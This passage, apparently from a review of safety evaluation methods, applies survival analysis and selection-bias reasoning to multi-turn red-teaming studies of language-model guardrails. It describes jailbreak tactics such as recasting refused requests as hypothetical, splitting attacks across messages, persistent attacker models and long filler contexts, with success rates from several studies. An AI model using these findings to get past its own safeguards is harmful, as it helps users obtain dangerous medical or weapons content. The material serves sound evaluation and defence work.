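If prompts' chances of success follow a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, the hazard (the chance that an attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed) falls from 5% on the first attempt to 2.5% on attempt 11 and 0.5% on attempt 91, even though each prompt's chance is fixed. This decline depends on users repeating the same prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats repeated attempts on one harmful prompt separately from attempts that each draw a new one. With the same parameters, 92% of users who switch prompts every time succeed within 50 attempts, compared with 60% of those who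 keep the same prompt. The average chance on a first attempt is 5% in both groups, but some users who keep the same prompt have one that almost never works.

### When users leave

In real use, people can also stop before they get a harmful answer, and this can raise the hazard. Suppose 800 casual and 200 persistent users send harmful requests. Casual users get a harmful answer on 2% of their requests, while persistent users get one on 12% because they word their requests better. After each refusal, half of the casual users leave and all of the persistent ones try again. The table compares this case with the fragile and sturdy conversations.

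| Attempt or round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile share of remaining conversations | 50% | 41% | 33% | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| Hazard, fragile and sturdy conversations | 15.5% | 13.0% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Persistent share of remaining users | 20% | 31% | 45% | 59% | 72% | 82% |
| Hazard, casual and persistent users | 4.0% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 10.2% |

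The hazard across the remaining users more than doubles, though again no individual user's risk has changed. The direction of the trend depends on which users leave the count faster. Persistent users leave when they succeed, but casual users give up at a much higher rate. Only conversation logs can show how many people leave after a refusal.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is the usual tool for incomplete records. It multiplies the observed chances of surviving each step, as in the formula for S(t). It treats people who leave as censored, counting them only until they leave, and assumes they would have had the same risk as those who stay. That assumption fails here, so the estimator puts the share of users who would succeed within six attempts at 36%. The true share would have been 20% if everyone had stayed, and only 14% actually succeeded.

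A test with a fixed number of turns avoids this problem, because no simulated user gives up early. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a safety training method for models that handle images and text, applies the Kaplan-Meier estimator to such a test. The event is the first turn at which an answer scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, and dialogues still safe after ten turns are censored. On some of the test sets, fewer than half of the base model's dialogues stayed safe, while the trained model's dialogues stayed safe for longer.

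A success rate can also stay steady because opposite trends cancel out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents carry out harmful actions by planting instructions in material that the agents read. Overall, the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant for each model. But for several models, successful attacks accumulated faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants reused something that had worked. A small number of skilled people also produced a disproportionate share of the results. The steady overall rate may therefore combine participants who were learning with others who were running out of ideas.

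### Past events or different cases

The counts in *TAF-MED* imply that at least 70% of conversations with an unsafe answer at turn 2 also had one at turn 3. The rate was 17% among conversations with no earlier failure. The first unsafe answer may have made the second more likely, for example because the model continued in the same way. Or the failures may have clustered in conversations where the request was hard to refuse from the start.

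Economists studying unemployment met the same problem. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment itself harms their prospects or because some people were always at higher risk. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) calls the first true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence.

Heckman explains this with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means the event happens. If everyone has the same urn and puts the ball back after each draw, the past predicts nothing. If people have different urns, past draws help to predict future ones because they show what the urn contains, but they don't affect future draws. True state dependence arises when each red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn. Heckman also considers urns whose contents change at random, whatever the person draws. Recent draws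 then predict the next one better than old draws do, but there is still no true state dependence. A chat that wanders from topic to topic could behave this way.

To separate these explanations, the analyst needs each person's history and has to compare that person's outcomes over time. Counts of how many people experienced the event, and how often, aren't enough. One test estimates a person's probability of the event at different times and checks whether it changes with experience. Another predicts the current outcome from earlier ones and gives each person their own baseline, because a single baseline for everyone would make lasting differences between people look like an effect of the past.

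Heckman applied his methods to married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before still made current work more likely after he adjusted for differences between them, but inadequate adjustment greatly exaggerated the effect. He also found that the unmeasured differences faded over time, so a fixed baseline for each woman would not have been enough to account for them.

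A record of first failures can't support this comparison because it stops at each conversation's first failure. But researchers can copy a chatbot conversation at message 20 and send the next request from that point hundreds of times, which measures the risk of that one case directly. They can then send the same request after a different history. Heckman couldn't do this with people. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that models which seem robust on isolated prompts can fail quickly and reproducibly in structured dialogues, and attributes many of these failures to the dialogue history. This is evidence that history matters, but a history includes the user's messages as well as the model's earlier answers, and true dependence in Heckman's sense requires an effect of the earlier outcome.

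The shape of the hazard can also hint at whether the risk within each case changed. If every case has a constant risk and none leave, the pooled hazard can only stay level or fall. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured when agents in a waiting task gave in and ate, which isn't a safety failure either. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, the hazard was concentrated in the first two or three minutes, especially when the agent was given the persona of a child or someone with a craving. A mixture of agents with different constant risks could produce that pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hazard rose a second time between minutes 14 and 19, which constant risks can't explain.

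### Testing old successes again

Selection also distorts results when auditors build a test set from prompts that once worked. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts get a harmful answer 2% of the time, and the other 100 get one half the time. In a first round, about 18 of the weaker prompts and 50 of the stronger ones succeed. If the auditor sends these 68 to the same system again, only about 25 succeed, so the guardrail's failure rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 37%.

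This is regression to the mean. The first round selected prompts that had succeeded partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to later rounds. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) makes the same point about jailbreak datasets, where a prompt that qualified with one harmful answer may fail on every later attempt. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and many failed against the same model they had worked on before, although at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again.

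The reverse selection makes an unchanged guardrail seem to weaken. If the auditor keeps the 932 prompts that the system blocked in the first round, about 43 get through in the second, and the failure rate rises from 0% to 4.6%. In both cases the false change happens once, between the selection round and the first retest, and further retests of an unchanged system would stay around 37% or 4.6%. The auditor should therefore use the first retest as the baseline and ignore the selection round.

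### A survival analysis of conversations

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is one of the fullest survival analyses of chatbot conversations. It studies when models abandon a correct answer, which is not a safety failure. Nine models answered questions from a benchmark of 700 across 39 subjects. After a correct answer, the tester pushed back for up to eight rounds, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to a false claim of expertise. The event is the first round in which the model's answer no longer agrees with its correct one, and conversations in which the model keeps its answer for all eight rounds are censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

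*Firm or Fickle?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, includes a set-up that repeats one message and another that presents different messages in shuffled order. Without shuffling, the harshest message might always come last, and the hazard would then rise in the final round even if the model's resistance stayed the same.

Li and colleagues studied which features of a conversation predict an early failure. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure three kinds of drift: the change from one user message to the next, the distance between the conversation so far and the new message, and the running total of the changes between messages. They also included message length, subject, difficulty and the model's identity.

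They then fitted three types of survival model. A Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor in every round. An accelerated failure time model assumes that features stretch or shrink the time until failure. A random survival forest averages many decision trees and doesn't fix the form of the relationship in advance. On conversations held back for testing, all three were similarly good at ranking which would fail first. Scores ranged from 0.845 for the forest to 0.874 for the best accelerated failure time models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. The models differed more in the accuracy of their predicted probabilities, with an average squared error of about 0.34 for the Cox models and 0.18 for the accelerated failure time models.

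A sudden change between messages was the strongest warning sign. For GPT-4o, each additional unit of this drift was associated with about 4.7 times the hazard in the Cox model. This figure is a rough average because the hazard ratio varied over the rounds, which violates the model's main assumption.

Higher cumulative drift was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in the accelerated failure time models. This may be because a conversation has to survive another round to add to its total, so those with high totals may have been less likely to fail from the start. Li and colleagues suggest instead that language models adapt as the context shifts. They argue that the effect is genuine because two types of statistical model show it, but both used the same conversations, so the agreement doesn't rule out the first explanation. They also describe their high-risk group as the quarter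 of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and report that half of these failed within about four rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

A monitor can predict failures even when it is unclear whether the risk comes from the conversation's history or from a request that was hard all along. Li and colleagues turned one of their models into a monitor that raises an alert when failure looks likely within the next two rounds. It warned of 76% of failures, typically two rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. An alert based on drift alone caught 62% of failures and raised false alarms in 32% of those conversations.

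An auditor can apply the same hazard, treatment of censored conversations and checks on the models' assumptions to guardrails by counting a harmful answer as the event. The auditor would need new estimates, though, because a model that gives up a correct answer under social pressure may still refuse a harmful request. The rule for which conversations to include also needs to change. Li and colleagues kept only conversations that began with a correct answer. Applying the same rule to guardrails would mean dropping every conversation that began with a harmful answer, which would remove 1,054 of the 4,000 conversations in *TAF-MED*, probably including many of the most fragile.

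## Experiments in which a simulated user keeps asking

A simulated user doesn't give up after a refusal, so researchers can run every conversation to its planned end. Several teams ran such tests in 2026 and got different results. Models gave more harmful answers as the conversation went on in some tests, while in others the models that refused in the first rounds kept refusing. Much of the disagreement comes from what the simulated users asked for and how each team counted failures.

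### Safe answers at the 6th and 51st reply

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) has the longest conversations. The study tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played the user, instructed to keep pursuing the same aim. A fixed version of Llama Guard labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Depth is a message's position in the conversation, starting with the opening request at 0. The user and the model alternate, so depth 11 is the model's 6th answer and depth 101 is its 51st.

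In the short experiment, each side wrote two candidate messages on its turn, and the conversation continued from both until depth 11. Salmani and Lewis built ten of these trees for each model and request. They couldn't go much deeper this way because the number of branches doubles at every turn, so for depth 101 they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request.

| Model | Request | Safe, 1st answer | Safe, 6th answer | Safe, 51st answer |
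|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe answers fell by 47 percentage points over the five answers after the first, and by another 19 points over the next 45. The starting rates are rough because each tree has only two first answers. In the short experiment, each starting rate rests on 20 answers, and a model that fails 10% of the time would still give 20 safe answers in a row about one time in eight. The drop is much too large for this to matter. The small number of requests is a bigger limitation, because 2,500 conversations that open with the same request still cover only one request. Salmani and Lewis say they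 don't estimate how common the decline is across harmful requests.

The share of safe answers could also have fallen even if the risk of failure dropped with each answer. Salmani and Lewis kept scoring conversations after the first unsafe answer, so the later rates include conversations that had already failed. If a conversation that turns unsafe stays unsafe, then for GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the hazard (the chance that a still-safe conversation fails at the next answer) would average about 13% per answer up to the 6th and about 1% per answer from there to the 51st. This kind of drop happens when fragile conversations fail first. Some conversations probably went back to safe answers, so these figures aren't estimates of the real hazard, but the published rates are compatible with a hazard that falls steeply.

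*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead ended each conversation at its first failure. An attacking model pursued five harmful aims against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing of aim and model. Three of the 15 conversations failed in round 1, and a fourth failed in round 2 after the attacker reframed its request. The hazard was therefore 20% in round 1 (3 of 15), 8% in round 2 (1 of the remaining 12) and zero afterwards.

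The 11 conversations without a failure ran for all ten rounds and supplied at least 85 answers after round 2. If each answer independently had a 3% chance of failing, all 85 would still be safe about 8% of the time. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a 3% failure rate after round 2, and answers within one conversation aren't actually independent. Owiredu-Ashley presents the results as observations from a pilot study and doesn't claim that they are stable properties of the models.

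In the surviving conversations, scores varied at first and then settled near outright refusal by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have detected persistent harmful intent and become stricter. But the attacker may also have become less effective.

### Simulated users that drift or refuse

The attacker in *ADVERSA* was a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Owiredu-Ashley had fine-tuned on single harmful prompts. In trial runs of 30 rounds, it began to drift from its goal after about 15 and to copy the polite tone of the target model. By rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights. A chart of harmful answers from such a run would make the guardrail look stronger in later rounds because the attacker had stopped testing it.

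Owiredu-Ashley reduced this problem by limiting conversations to ten rounds and telling the attacker not to mirror the other side. The attacker still refused three times to write an attack, always in conversations with Gemini. A round in which the attacker refuses looks like one in which the tested model resisted, so these refusals make the model seem more resistant than it is. The paper reports losing three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but its counts imply that Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, so the loss was about 7%.

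An attacker without special training could distort the results much more. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. At that refusal rate, if 10% of the attacks sent succeeded, the measured failure rate would be only 1.5% per round.

The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment was an ordinary safety-trained model that had to stay in role for 50 messages. They were mainly concerned that the user might become more effective as the conversation went on, so they had Llama Guard score its messages as well as the answers. The share of user messages labelled safe generally rose, staying near or above half after depths 30 to 40, while the answers became less safe. Salmani and Lewis conclude that increasingly explicit requests can't explain the decline, and suggest that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers influence what the answering model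 writes next.

This is a useful check, but a user can still pursue the harmful aim with a message labelled safe. "Can you explain the second step?" is harmless by itself, but if the previous answer contained the first half of a dangerous procedure, the user is requesting the other half. Salmani and Lewis make the same point about indirect wording and harmless-looking follow-ups.

The milder messages could also be a result of the model's failures rather than their cause, because a user who has been refused has to state the harmful request again, while a user who is getting answers only has to ask for more. Or the user model may have drifted from its aim, which would also make its messages safer. That would make it harder to explain why the answers were still unsafe, unless Llama Guard was reacting to the earlier text. Salmani and Lewis warn that scoring with the full conversation in view may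 have this effect. They mention comparing it with scoring each turn separately, but don't report the figures.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, checked their simulated user more thoroughly. They had a model play a child aged 7 to 11 and altered its internal activations to suppress refusals. A second model then examined 500 of its messages and found no refusals. Three human annotators also rated 100 messages, 70% as clearly childlike and 26% as childlike with minor issues. Such checks take little effort, and without them a researcher can't tell whether a change over the rounds comes from the tested model or from the one playing the user.

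### What the follow-ups add to the request

A researcher can also write the user's messages in advance, which keeps them from drifting. *TAF-MED* did this with 500 medical scenarios and eight models. Every model received the same three messages in each scenario, with its own earlier answers left in the conversation. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26% to 63%, then fell to 53%.

The second message isn't a repeat of the first, so the rise may not mean that the guardrail gives way after one refusal. In the first message, the user describes serious symptoms, says they intend to treat themselves and asks for a medicine. Some follow-ups recast the question as general or hypothetical, or ask it about another patient. Others ask about doses, alternatives or what to request at a pharmacy. No conversation starts with a recast question, so it's unclear from the data whether the models would have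 answered one just as readily at turn 1.

The published counts allow a comparison between turns 2 and 3 because both used the same seven types of follow-up. The table covers the 2,915 conversations that were safe at turn 1.

| Type of follow-up | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General, hypothetical or about another patient | 72% | 50% |
| Dose, alternative or pharmacy | 32% | 35% |
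| All | 54% | 43% |

The fall in unsafe answers from 54% at turn 2 to 43% at turn 3 comes entirely from recast questions. Practical questions became slightly more likely to get an unsafe answer, so a single trend across turns can't describe both. The change in the mix of follow-ups doesn't explain the fall, because the turn-3 mix would have produced 54% again if each of the seven types had kept its turn-2 rate. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since *TAF-MED* didn't randomly assign follow-up types to scenarios.

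One of its sample conversations suggests that a second recast question may do worse because the model detects the repetition. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name an antibiotic at turn 1, then listed several at turn 2 in reply to a hypothetical question. At turn 3, it refused again and told the user, "You're asking the same question a third way". This refusal withheld little because the model had already given the names.

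Even when a script fixes the user's messages, the same message can be a different request depending on the model's earlier answers. In another sample conversation, the user's third message is a question about the usual frequency and course length for "that antibiotic". Llama 4 Maverick had named one at turn 2, so the question was clear. If a model had refused at turn 2, "that antibiotic" would not refer to any particular drug.

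Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, varied the content of the follow-ups. They began with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In some conversations the user explained that purpose at least once. In others the user only pushed back, rephrased the request, or wrote something empty such as "I see, okay." The researchers fixed the sequence of moves in advance and had a model write the wording. Each conversation had two to six answers, averaging four.

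A judge scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and each conversation received the score of its most harmful answer. With explanations, the share of conversations scoring at least 4 was higher than at the first answer for all 14 models. It rose from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise comes from scoring each conversation by its worst answer. If GPT-5.4 gave four independent answers, each with a 4.3% chance of scoring at least 4, about 16% of conversations would reach that score, which would account for most of its rise. The same calculation gives 33% for Qwen, so repetition alone leaves much of its rise unexplained.

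The conversations without explanations are a better comparison, since they cover the same range of lengths. Their average harmfulness was lower for every model (for example, 1.8 compared with 3.1 for OLMo-3.1-32B, and 1.7 compared with 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5). The content of the user's messages therefore mattered, not just their number. But an explanation changes the request, so this isn't clear evidence of a weaker guardrail. A model that becomes more forthcoming after hearing a legitimate reason may be treating two different requests differently, although Zheng and colleagues found that some models also became much more harmful as they became more forthcoming.

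### Adjusting for the first answer

Conversations that start badly may also end badly, whatever happens in between. Zheng and colleagues used a regression to account for this. It predicts a conversation's harmfulness from the harmfulness of the first answer and the number of explanations, with an adjustment for conversation length and a separate baseline for each model. Leaving out the adjustments, the result is roughly

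harmfulness = baseline + 0.56 × harmfulness of first answer + 0.35 × number of explanations

If two conversations with the same model have the same length and equally harmful first answers, the one with three more explanations is expected to score about one point higher. In a matching regression for usefulness, each explanation added 10.3 percentage points to the share of the user's harmless information needs that the model met.

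The adjustment separates the starting point from what the user added later, which a plain comparison of first and last answers can't do. But a conversation's score is the highest score among its answers, including the first, so a conversation that opens with a 4 can't score below 4. Some of the 0.56 therefore comes from how the score is defined. The regression also doesn't isolate depth. At a given length, a conversation with more explanations has fewer messages of other kinds, so the 0.35 reflects a comparison between explanations and other messages.

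Zheng and colleagues also argue that a firm refusal at the start brings no lasting safety advantage, because conversations ended at similar harmfulness levels (3.0 to 3.3) whether the first answer was a refusal or mostly helpful. But they grouped these conversations by how useful the first answer was. In their regression, which uses how harmful the first answer was, the starting point does matter, and each extra point at the start is associated with about half a point more at the end.

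### Lower scores without more harmful answers

A falling safety score can even mean that a model refuses more. Arif and colleagues ran 100 scenarios with their simulated child, each with five questions and five answers. A judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including content safety, age-appropriate language and emotional support. Writing Q for the average rating of the answer at turn t in conversation i, they fitted

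Qᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁t + uᵢ + εᵢₜ

where uᵢ gives each conversation its own baseline and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The degradation slope is −β₁, so a slope of 0.1 would mean that quality falls by a tenth of a point per turn.

The slopes were largest for Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and two of the Llama models (3.2-3B and 3.3-70B). They were close to zero for stronger models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Telling the models that the user was a child raised the scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell.

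The decline came mainly from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, particularly in the Llama models. There was no general increase in harmful content. In this test, a model's safety score could worsen as the conversation went on while its failure rate stayed the same or dropped. An auditor who took the falling score as a sign of a weaker filter would get the direction of the change wrong for such a model.

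One of the benchmark's ten categories is ordinary, harmless information-seeking, which helps show what kind of change this is. Any increase in refusals there would be an increase in false refusals. If answer quality fell at the same rate on harmless and risky questions, the model would probably be getting worse at long conversations in general, or refusing more whatever the topic. A decline only on risky questions would suggest that the model was growing more cautious about those topics. The overall slopes can't distinguish these cases because they average over all ten categories.

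Arif and colleagues also report the peak drop, the first answer's score minus the lowest later score, which reached 0.959 points. This measure is usually positive even when there is no trend, because it compares the first score with the lowest of the four later ones. If scores vary randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average peak drop is about 0.5 points. The slope doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence of a decline.

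### Why the curves have different shapes

The five tests used different users and plotted different quantities.

| Test | Simulated user | Answers per conversation | Quantity reported | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | Copy of the tested model | 6 or 51 | Safe answers at each depth, including after failures | Steep fall, then a slow one |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Fine-tuned attacker | Up to 10 | First failures | Failures in rounds 1 and 2 only |
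| *TAF-MED* | Fixed messages | 3 | Unsafe answers at each turn | Rise, then a smaller fall |
| Arif and colleagues | Model playing a child | 5 | Quality of answers | Decline in weaker models |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fixed moves worded by a model | 2 to 6 | Most harmful answer | Higher than at the first answer |

The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve even within one dataset. Between turns 2 and 3 of *TAF-MED*, the rate of unsafe answers and the hazard both fell, while the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer rose. Zheng and colleagues use the most harmful answer so far, a measure that can never improve as a conversation gets longer.

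The studies also used different models. Salmani and Lewis tested fairly small open-weight models and Owiredu-Ashley tested leading commercial ones, so the late decline in one study and the late firmness in the other needn't conflict. In *TAF-MED*, where all the models received the same messages, the share of unsafe answers from Grok 4.3 went from 15% to 26% and then to 12%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 26% to 91% and then to 86%. Technical settings also matter. When the researchers standardised the models' sampling settings and output limits and collected the answers again, GPT-5.4's share of unsafe answers at turn 3 was 19 points lower.

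*ADVERSA* gave each judge the aim and the latest answer but none of the earlier ones, so a judge could miss harmful information that a model gave out over several answers. The judge in *TAF-MED* received the whole conversation up to that point. It counted general medical information as unsafe if it helped with the plan the user had declared at turn 1, even though the same information might be fine in reply to a stranger's question. Under this rule, a model that treats each question separately would fail more often at later turns.

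*ADVERSA* used the three tested models as its judges. All three gave each of the four failures a 4 or 5. They disagreed mostly over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which wouldn't affect the failure count. But in several other rounds, a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel. Even when the judges agreed, they could have been wrong, since they may miss the same things and each scored some of its own answers.

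*TAF-MED* has the stronger check on its automated judge. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge matched their agreed labels on 94.3% of answers. It missed some failures. The judge found at least one in 66.0% of these conversations, while the physicians found at least one in 70.5%. Its agreement with them was 96% at turn 1 and 93% at turns 2 and 3, so judging errors are very unlikely to explain the 37-point jump between the first two turns.

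### Depth and content grow together

None of these experiments isolates the effect of conversation length, because each exchange also adds a repeated request or a new reason, and another answer from the model. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this and describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence, without attributing it to the number of turns. In Arif and colleagues' test, some of the child's goals call for questions that gradually push towards an unsuitable explanation, so the later requests are harder by design.

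Zheng and colleagues' conversations come closest to testing the effect of length alone, because some user messages, such as "I see, okay.", add a turn but no content. Answers to these messages were less harmful than the model's average, while answers to a request repeated with a harmless purpose were 0.84 points more harmful. This suggests that an extra turn does little harm by itself, but the evidence is weak because an empty message gives the model little to answer. A proper test would send the original request after several empty exchanges and compare the answer with the one the model gives when the same request opens the conversation.

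## Experiments that hold the request fixed and vary what comes before it

To separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content, a researcher can end every conversation with the same request, word for word, and change only what comes before it. A higher failure rate then can't come from a worse final request. It can't come from users leaving either, because the researcher decides which history each conversation gets.

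The researcher starts with a set of final requests that make sense by themselves, unlike the question about "that antibiotic" in *TAF-MED*, and places each one after several histories with the same number of messages and roughly the same length. The table lists the histories with invented failure rates.

| History before the request | Failure rate | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
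| None | 5% | | |
| Harmless, unrelated topic | 7% | None | Length |
| Harmless, same topic | 10% | Harmless, unrelated topic | Topic |
| Earlier harmful request, refused | 4% | | |
| Same earlier request, answered | 25% | Same earlier request, refused | Precedent |

In this example, length adds 2 points and topic adds 3, while an earlier harmful answer adds 21 points compared with an earlier refusal. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would find a 20-point rise and might blame it on long conversations.

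The precedent comparison keeps the user's earlier message the same and changes only the model's reply, so it tests for true state dependence in Heckman's sense. Comparing the history that contains a refused request with the harmless history on the same topic would be less informative, because the two differ both in the model's reply and in whether the user has already revealed a harmful aim.

Every trial is a new conversation, and the trials run in random order so that the researcher doesn't mistake a model update during the experiment for an effect of the history. Each combination of history and request needs many repeats, because refusals can vary by chance. The judge should see only the final request and answer, so that the earlier messages can't influence the label. The researcher should also put harmless requests after the same histories, to distinguish a shift in the threshold from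 a loss of sensitivity.

Unlike Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the studies below fix the request or come close, but each includes only some of these histories.

### After one earlier exchange

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment closest to this design. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution, a kind of request that models sometimes refuse. Each request came after one of four histories: nothing, a harmless factual question on the same topic, a more extreme version of the same request, or an extreme request on another topic. The models usually refused the extreme requests. Each model received every combination of request and history ten times, and two judge models labelled the final answers without access to the history. The table gives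 the share of final requests that five of the models answered.

| Model | No history | After a harmless question, same topic | After the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

One harmless exchange made all nine models less likely to answer, by 17.8 points overall. If every extra turn weakened a guardrail, we would expect them to become more likely to answer. But the harmless question also introduced the topic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Jordan identifies the missing condition as a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

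The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Haiku 4.5 answered 16 points less often after refusing the extreme version than with no history, but 13.5 points more often than after a harmless question. Jordan recommends the no-history baseline and warns that using the harmless question instead would change the conclusion for five of the nine models. The no-history baseline is the right one for finding out whether a user gains anything by making the extreme request first. But a conversation with no history is also shorter, so the harmless question is the fairer baseline for measuring how the content of the earlier exchange affects the answer.

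A refusal can affect later answers even when the subject changes. After refusals on other topics, Opus 5 answered 16.8 points more often than with no history and Opus 4.5 answered 10.7 points more often, but five other models answered significantly less often. Data without random assignment can't establish such an effect. Jordan cites a red-teaming study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which the attack success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. That fall may come from the kinds of requests in those conversations rather than from the refusal. Jordan's design rules out that explanation because every request appears after every history.

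These results for opinion requests don't carry over to other requests. Jordan repeated the test with six models on requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. An earlier refusal of a larger version of the request didn't significantly raise any model's rate of answering. For Opus 5, it raised the rate by 36.5 points on the opinion requests but lowered it by 13.3 points on the benchmark requests. Jordan left clearly harmful requests out of both tests, so neither directly measures how often a guardrail fails.

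Jordan didn't test earlier compliance, but quotes a result from Meincke and colleagues (2026), who tested the same version of GPT-5 mini that Jordan did. When a script made it look as if the model had already complied with a milder request, the share of objectionable requests it didn't refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's test, an earlier refusal changed the model's rate by only 5.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The two studies used different requests and counted success differently, so the comparison only weakly suggests that earlier compliance matters more than earlier refusal.

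A smaller test used requests that really were harmful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make its refusals more constructive. To detect when the model is inclined to refuse, the method measures how closely the model's activity just before answering matches a pattern associated with refusal. This detector fires when the average match is positive. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fired for 93.0% of 200 harmful prompts sent alone, and for 89.5% when a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer came first.

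That is a net loss of seven prompts, from 186 to 179. If the signal changed on only seven prompts, all in the same direction, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it disappeared on 15 and appeared on eight, that figure would be about 20%. Kwon and colleagues report only the totals, which fit either case. The signal is also an imperfect stand-in for refusals, so the test doesn't show how many more harmful answers a user would have received.

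### After long neutral text

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested contexts much longer than a single exchange. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs for AI agents that use tools. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. They also padded harmless tasks in the same way, which shows whether a change is specific to the guardrail.

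With 200,000 random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate.

Both agents also did worse on the harmless tasks, which changes how to interpret these figures. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, so its extra refusals probably don't mean that its guardrail got stronger. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero. It refused less often, but it could no longer do much of what anyone asked, harmful or not. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that one guardrail had strengthened and the other weakened, when both agents had mainly become worse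 at long inputs.

The filler in these tests came after the task, so they measured whether an agent still acts on an instruction far back in its input. In a long conversation, by contrast, the user's new request comes at the end. Hadeliya and colleagues also tried putting random filler before the task, which is closer to a long history, although 200,000 random tokens don't resemble anything a person would type. Both of the agents they compared this way lost ability more slowly than when the filler came after the task.

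Length may matter more when the harmful aim isn't stated outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that they generally refused explicit harmful requests, but refused less often when they had to infer the aim from scattered pieces, particularly in longer texts. The models could often infer the aim, so a failure to understand it doesn't fully explain why they refused less often.

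### The same content in one message or several

Another approach keeps the user's words the same and changes only how many messages they are split across. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, did this with attacks that disguised a harmful request. They sent each attack to one of eight models, once as a single message and once in pieces, and labelled 382 of these pairs by hand. The attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% in several.

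This small average may hide differences between models. Among successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only when sent in one. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only in one message and none worked only over several. Gibbs and colleagues add the two percentages and call the sum an asymmetry, which is 50% for Claude 3 Opus.

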